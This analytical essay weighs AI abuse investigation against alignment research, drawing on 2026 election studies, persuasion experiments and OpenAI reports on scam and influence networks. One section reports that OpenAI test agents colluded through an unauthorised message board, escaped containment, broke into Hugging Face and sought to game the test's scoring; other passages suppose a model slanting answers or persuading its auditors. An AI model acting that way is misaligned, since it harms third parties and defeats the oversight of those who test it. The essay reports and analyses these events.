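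These advertisements also have little to do with how many investigators an AI company needs. Campaigns published them in their own names, and only about 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertising. An investigator at OpenAI would have had grounds to intervene only if a campaign had used OpenAI's models and broken the company's rules.

Covert foreign campaigns are much closer to an investigator's work, and they seem to have had little success. CNA reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on the social network X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation published more than 150,000 posts, but that number doesn't measure how many people read them. Political scientist Chong Ja Ian pointed out, however, that companies may have quietly stopped some attempts and that others may still be unknown.

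The American government had cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had set up election units. These units may have helped keep the election quiet, but independent tests suggest that the companies' safeguards had gaps. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

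Chatbots' wrong answers to sincere questions may have caused more confusion than foreign agents did. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults, roughly 20 million people, had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also cites tests in which answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate 92% to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish. If each of those 20 million people had asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.6 million would have received a wrong answer, though many would have found the right one elsewhere. Abuse investigators would not look for these errors, because nobody involved meant any harm.

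### Persuasion experiments and real votes

The fears of 2023 could still come true if AI becomes much better than people at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a partner, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was an AI model or a person. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

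The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift 6.6 pence above the control group's, and AI raised it 21.3 pence above the control group's.

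Most of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

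Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

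Persuading voters is harder than persuading study participants, who were paid to read what their partner wrote. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had received the message. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that persuading one person would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But a campaign can easily buy more television time, and it has no comparable way to get millions of voters to talk to a chatbot.

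Suppose an election has a million voters, and moving people's opinions by one point out of 100 changes one vote for every hundred of those people. This is a generous estimate of the effect on votes, since people can change their minds about a policy without switching parties.

| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | Votes changed at the immediate effect (12.9 points) | Votes changed at the effect months later (1.9 points) |
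|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,290 | 190 |
| 10% | 12,900 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 64,500 | 9,500 |

Talking to voters just before they vote instead of months earlier multiplies the effect by almost seven, but reaching half of them instead of 1% multiplies it by fifty. A campaign would struggle to reach that many people. An AI company with a popular chatbot already reaches them, so a model that slanted its own answers would already have an audience. In that case, there would be no malicious customer for abuse investigators to look for, and detecting the slant would fall to alignment researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

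Open Philanthropy funded the study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who thank Holden Karnofsky and Jared Kaplan in the acknowledgements. Effective altruist money therefore went towards measuring a danger from present AI, although the study concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial one.

### Fraud that OpenAI caught

OpenAI's threat reports describe victims who lost money to people using its products. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that investigators named "Date Bait". The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at young Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist directed the men to the messaging service Telegram, where a scammer using ChatGPT posed as a "mentor" and pressed them to pay for a series of invented tasks. After the last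 and largest payment, which the scammers called the "kill", they blocked the victim.

OpenAI thought that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify this. At $3,000 a day, they would have made about $1.1 million a year, enough to pay three investigators $300,000 each. That figure would be too high if scammers exaggerated their results to impress a supervisor, and too low if the network handled some victims without ChatGPT.

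In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. It may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify this either and did not know the total loss. Some of the people typing the messages may have been victims too, since the network kept records of workers' debts and discussed escape attempts.

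OpenAI began that investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. Such reports count only the networks that someone caught, so they are a poor guide to the total. Ecologists estimate fish populations by comparing two separate catches, and the same method can estimate the number of scam networks. For example, if OpenAI found 40 networks, WhatsApp independently found 50, and 10 were on both lists, WhatsApp would have found a quarter of OpenAI's 40. Its 50 would then probably be about a quarter of all the networks, which puts the total at about 200. But the companies share leads, which puts more networks on both lists and makes the estimate too low.

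There appears to be no independent estimate of how much money people have lost to fraudsters who used AI companies' models. Victims who go to the police rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the messages. But there is some outside evidence that the victims are real. The FBI publicly warned about another scheme in OpenAI's February report, in which fake law firms offered to recover money that people had lost to scammers.

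It is also unclear how much of this fraud would have happened without AI. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) explains that most of the scammers the company banned used AI within their existing methods, often to translate messages. Even translation can matter, because a network that can suddenly write good Indonesian may find many new victims. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them.

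That ratio favours the company less than it seems to. OpenAI reports that people ask for help with suspected scams millions of times a month. If the number were 3 million and the ratio three to one, scammers would be using ChatGPT about a million times a month. The uses also differ in effect, because a scammer can send one translated message to a thousand people, while someone who asks whether a text is genuine may never have intended to pay.

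### Influence operations and their readers

OpenAI's threat reports also cover covert political campaigns, whose reach is easier to measure than their harm. One Russian operation promoted a supposed research institute that put false authors' names on real academic articles. Posts from its invented supporters got few views, but its Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Fortune checked part of OpenAI's account and found a listed author who had not known the institute's site was using her name. An Iranian operation got almost 100 fabricated articles into real news outlets, most of them about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms.

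OpenAI judged that using AI content did not determine whether an operation found readers. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more. This agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution.

The February report also gives some evidence on whether refusing a customer prevents harm. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The refusal may have delayed the planners. An amateur with no alternative might have given up, but this organisation had hundreds of staff and its own AI models.

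OpenAI also chooses which campaigns to publicise. Its *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) exposed accounts, probably Chinese, that posed as Americans and complained that data centres raised electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if the public associates such complaints with a foreign government. The campaign may have been as OpenAI described it, but the report gives no figures for how many people it reached, so readers cannot judge whether it mattered.

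### The developer platform

Few cases of abuse on OpenAI's developer platform are public. Among the operations described here, only Date Bait is known to have involved a customer of that platform. The scammers used ChatGPT for advertisements and translation, and the developer platform to automate some of their conversations on Telegram. Each developer who abuses the platform could do much more damage than a person typing into ChatGPT, who can deceive only a few people at once, because a program can send messages to thousands.

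Few cases are public, perhaps because such abuse is uncommon or because it is harder to see. Victims interact with a developer's software rather than directly with OpenAI, and a flirtatious receptionist in a scam may look much like a character in a legal companionship app. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many developers it has investigated or banned. The 2023 complaint that too few people were watching the platform remains unproven, though if it were right, we would expect few published cases.

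### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and the evaluator METR published reports on the attack in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

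This was an alignment failure, because the agents tried to do well on the test by means their developers had not intended. It was also a present harm, because Hugging Face is a real company with customers. OpenAI's abuse investigators could not have prevented the attack by banning an account, because no OpenAI customer had asked for it.

OpenAI had told the agents to hack and put them in a test environment that failed to contain them. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do, so someone sceptical of alignment research could call the incident an ordinary security failure. But isolation is a second line of defence. Companies give agents internet access because customers want them to do useful work there, and an agent outside a test environment has to stay within its instructions even when nothing contains it.

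Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI was slow to detect this even though it was running the experiment itself, so the lack of known earlier incidents is weaker evidence that none occurred. However, the number of agents does not measure the damage, and a test meant to reveal dangerous abilities puts models under unusual conditions.

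### What a quiet record can mean

If nobody reports much harm, the danger may be small, the safeguards may be good, or the harm may be going unnoticed. In the example below, someone starts out thinking these three explanations of a quiet election are equally likely. The percentages in the second column are invented.

| Explanation | Chance of a quiet election if it is true | Probability after a quiet election |
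|---|---|---|
| AI manipulation poses little danger | 90% | 37.5% |
| Safeguards stop it | 80% | 33.3% |
| It happens, but nobody notices | 70% | 29.2% |

Each probability in the last column is the explanation's figure in the second column divided by the sum of all three figures. The quiet election barely changes the odds, because all three explanations predict it. Evidence that fits only one or two of them would change the odds much more. The Brennan Center's tests count against the idea that safeguards explain the quiet midterms. The election result counts against a large hidden effect late in the campaign, because the Democrats won much as the polls had predicted. But comparing the result with the polls could not reveal an earlier effect, since voters whom AI had already persuaded would have told pollsters their new opinion.

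A company that finds few cases of abuse should move investigators to other work if the danger is small, keep them if they are preventing abuse, and hire more if they are missing most of it. An executive who sees only the short list of cases cannot tell which to do.

### Comparing fraud with a catastrophe

OpenAI can count fraud cases and improve its estimate as more come in. It can't do this for a catastrophe that could happen only once, and an extinction would leave nobody to count it. By November 2026, ChatGPT had been public for four years and no AI system had caused a global catastrophe. If the chance of one were 10% every year, there would still be about a 66% chance of four years without one (0.9⁴ = 0.656). If the yearly chance were one in a million, four years without one would be almost certain. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should now favour the smaller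 one by only about 60 to 40, although they differ by a factor of 100,000. Later systems will also be more capable, so the early years may be a poor guide to their risk.

Lesser incidents can provide evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI would probably require agents to exceed their instructions, get around their containment, avoid being stopped, and be capable of enormous damage. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence that the early steps can happen together. It is much weaker evidence that agents could do enormous damage, because breaking into one company is very far from killing billions of people, and the attack ended within days.

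Deciding where to assign the next employee requires knowing how much harm one more person would prevent, as well as how large the harms from misalignment and abuse are. One more person may prevent very little of either. OpenAI's 2025 report describes scammers who try to restart after a ban. If a banned network opens new accounts the next day, the investigator may have protected only the people it would have scammed that night. An alignment researcher can also spend a year on a method that fails.

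### How each side reads the same events

An abuse investigator can point out that fraud has victims now, and that the FBI has warned some of them. She can add that the feared election disaster did not happen in 2024 or 2026 partly because it was hard to reach large numbers of voters, whereas a scammer needs to reach only one lonely person at a time. In her view, the Hugging Face attack is another reason to spend money on monitoring, fast response and ordinary security, in which abuse teams have more experience than researchers who study superintelligence.

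An alignment researcher looking at these events may notice that people ran romance scams by post and telegram long before computers, and that AI has so far mostly made old crimes cheaper to commit. But it is new for seven hundred software agents to join an attack that nobody ordered. He can also answer those who call extinction speculative by pointing out that the election forecasts, too, concerned a harm that had not yet happened. He might say that the employees were right to ask for more staff, and that he is right to ask for more as well.

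His comparison is weaker in one respect, because the alignment researcher's forecast has no date by which it can be checked. After an election, researchers could look for the predicted harm and report that they had found little, but a company could fund his work for decades without learning whether the danger was ever real. The investigator can show that fraud continues, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let her show how much hiring one more person like her would reduce it.
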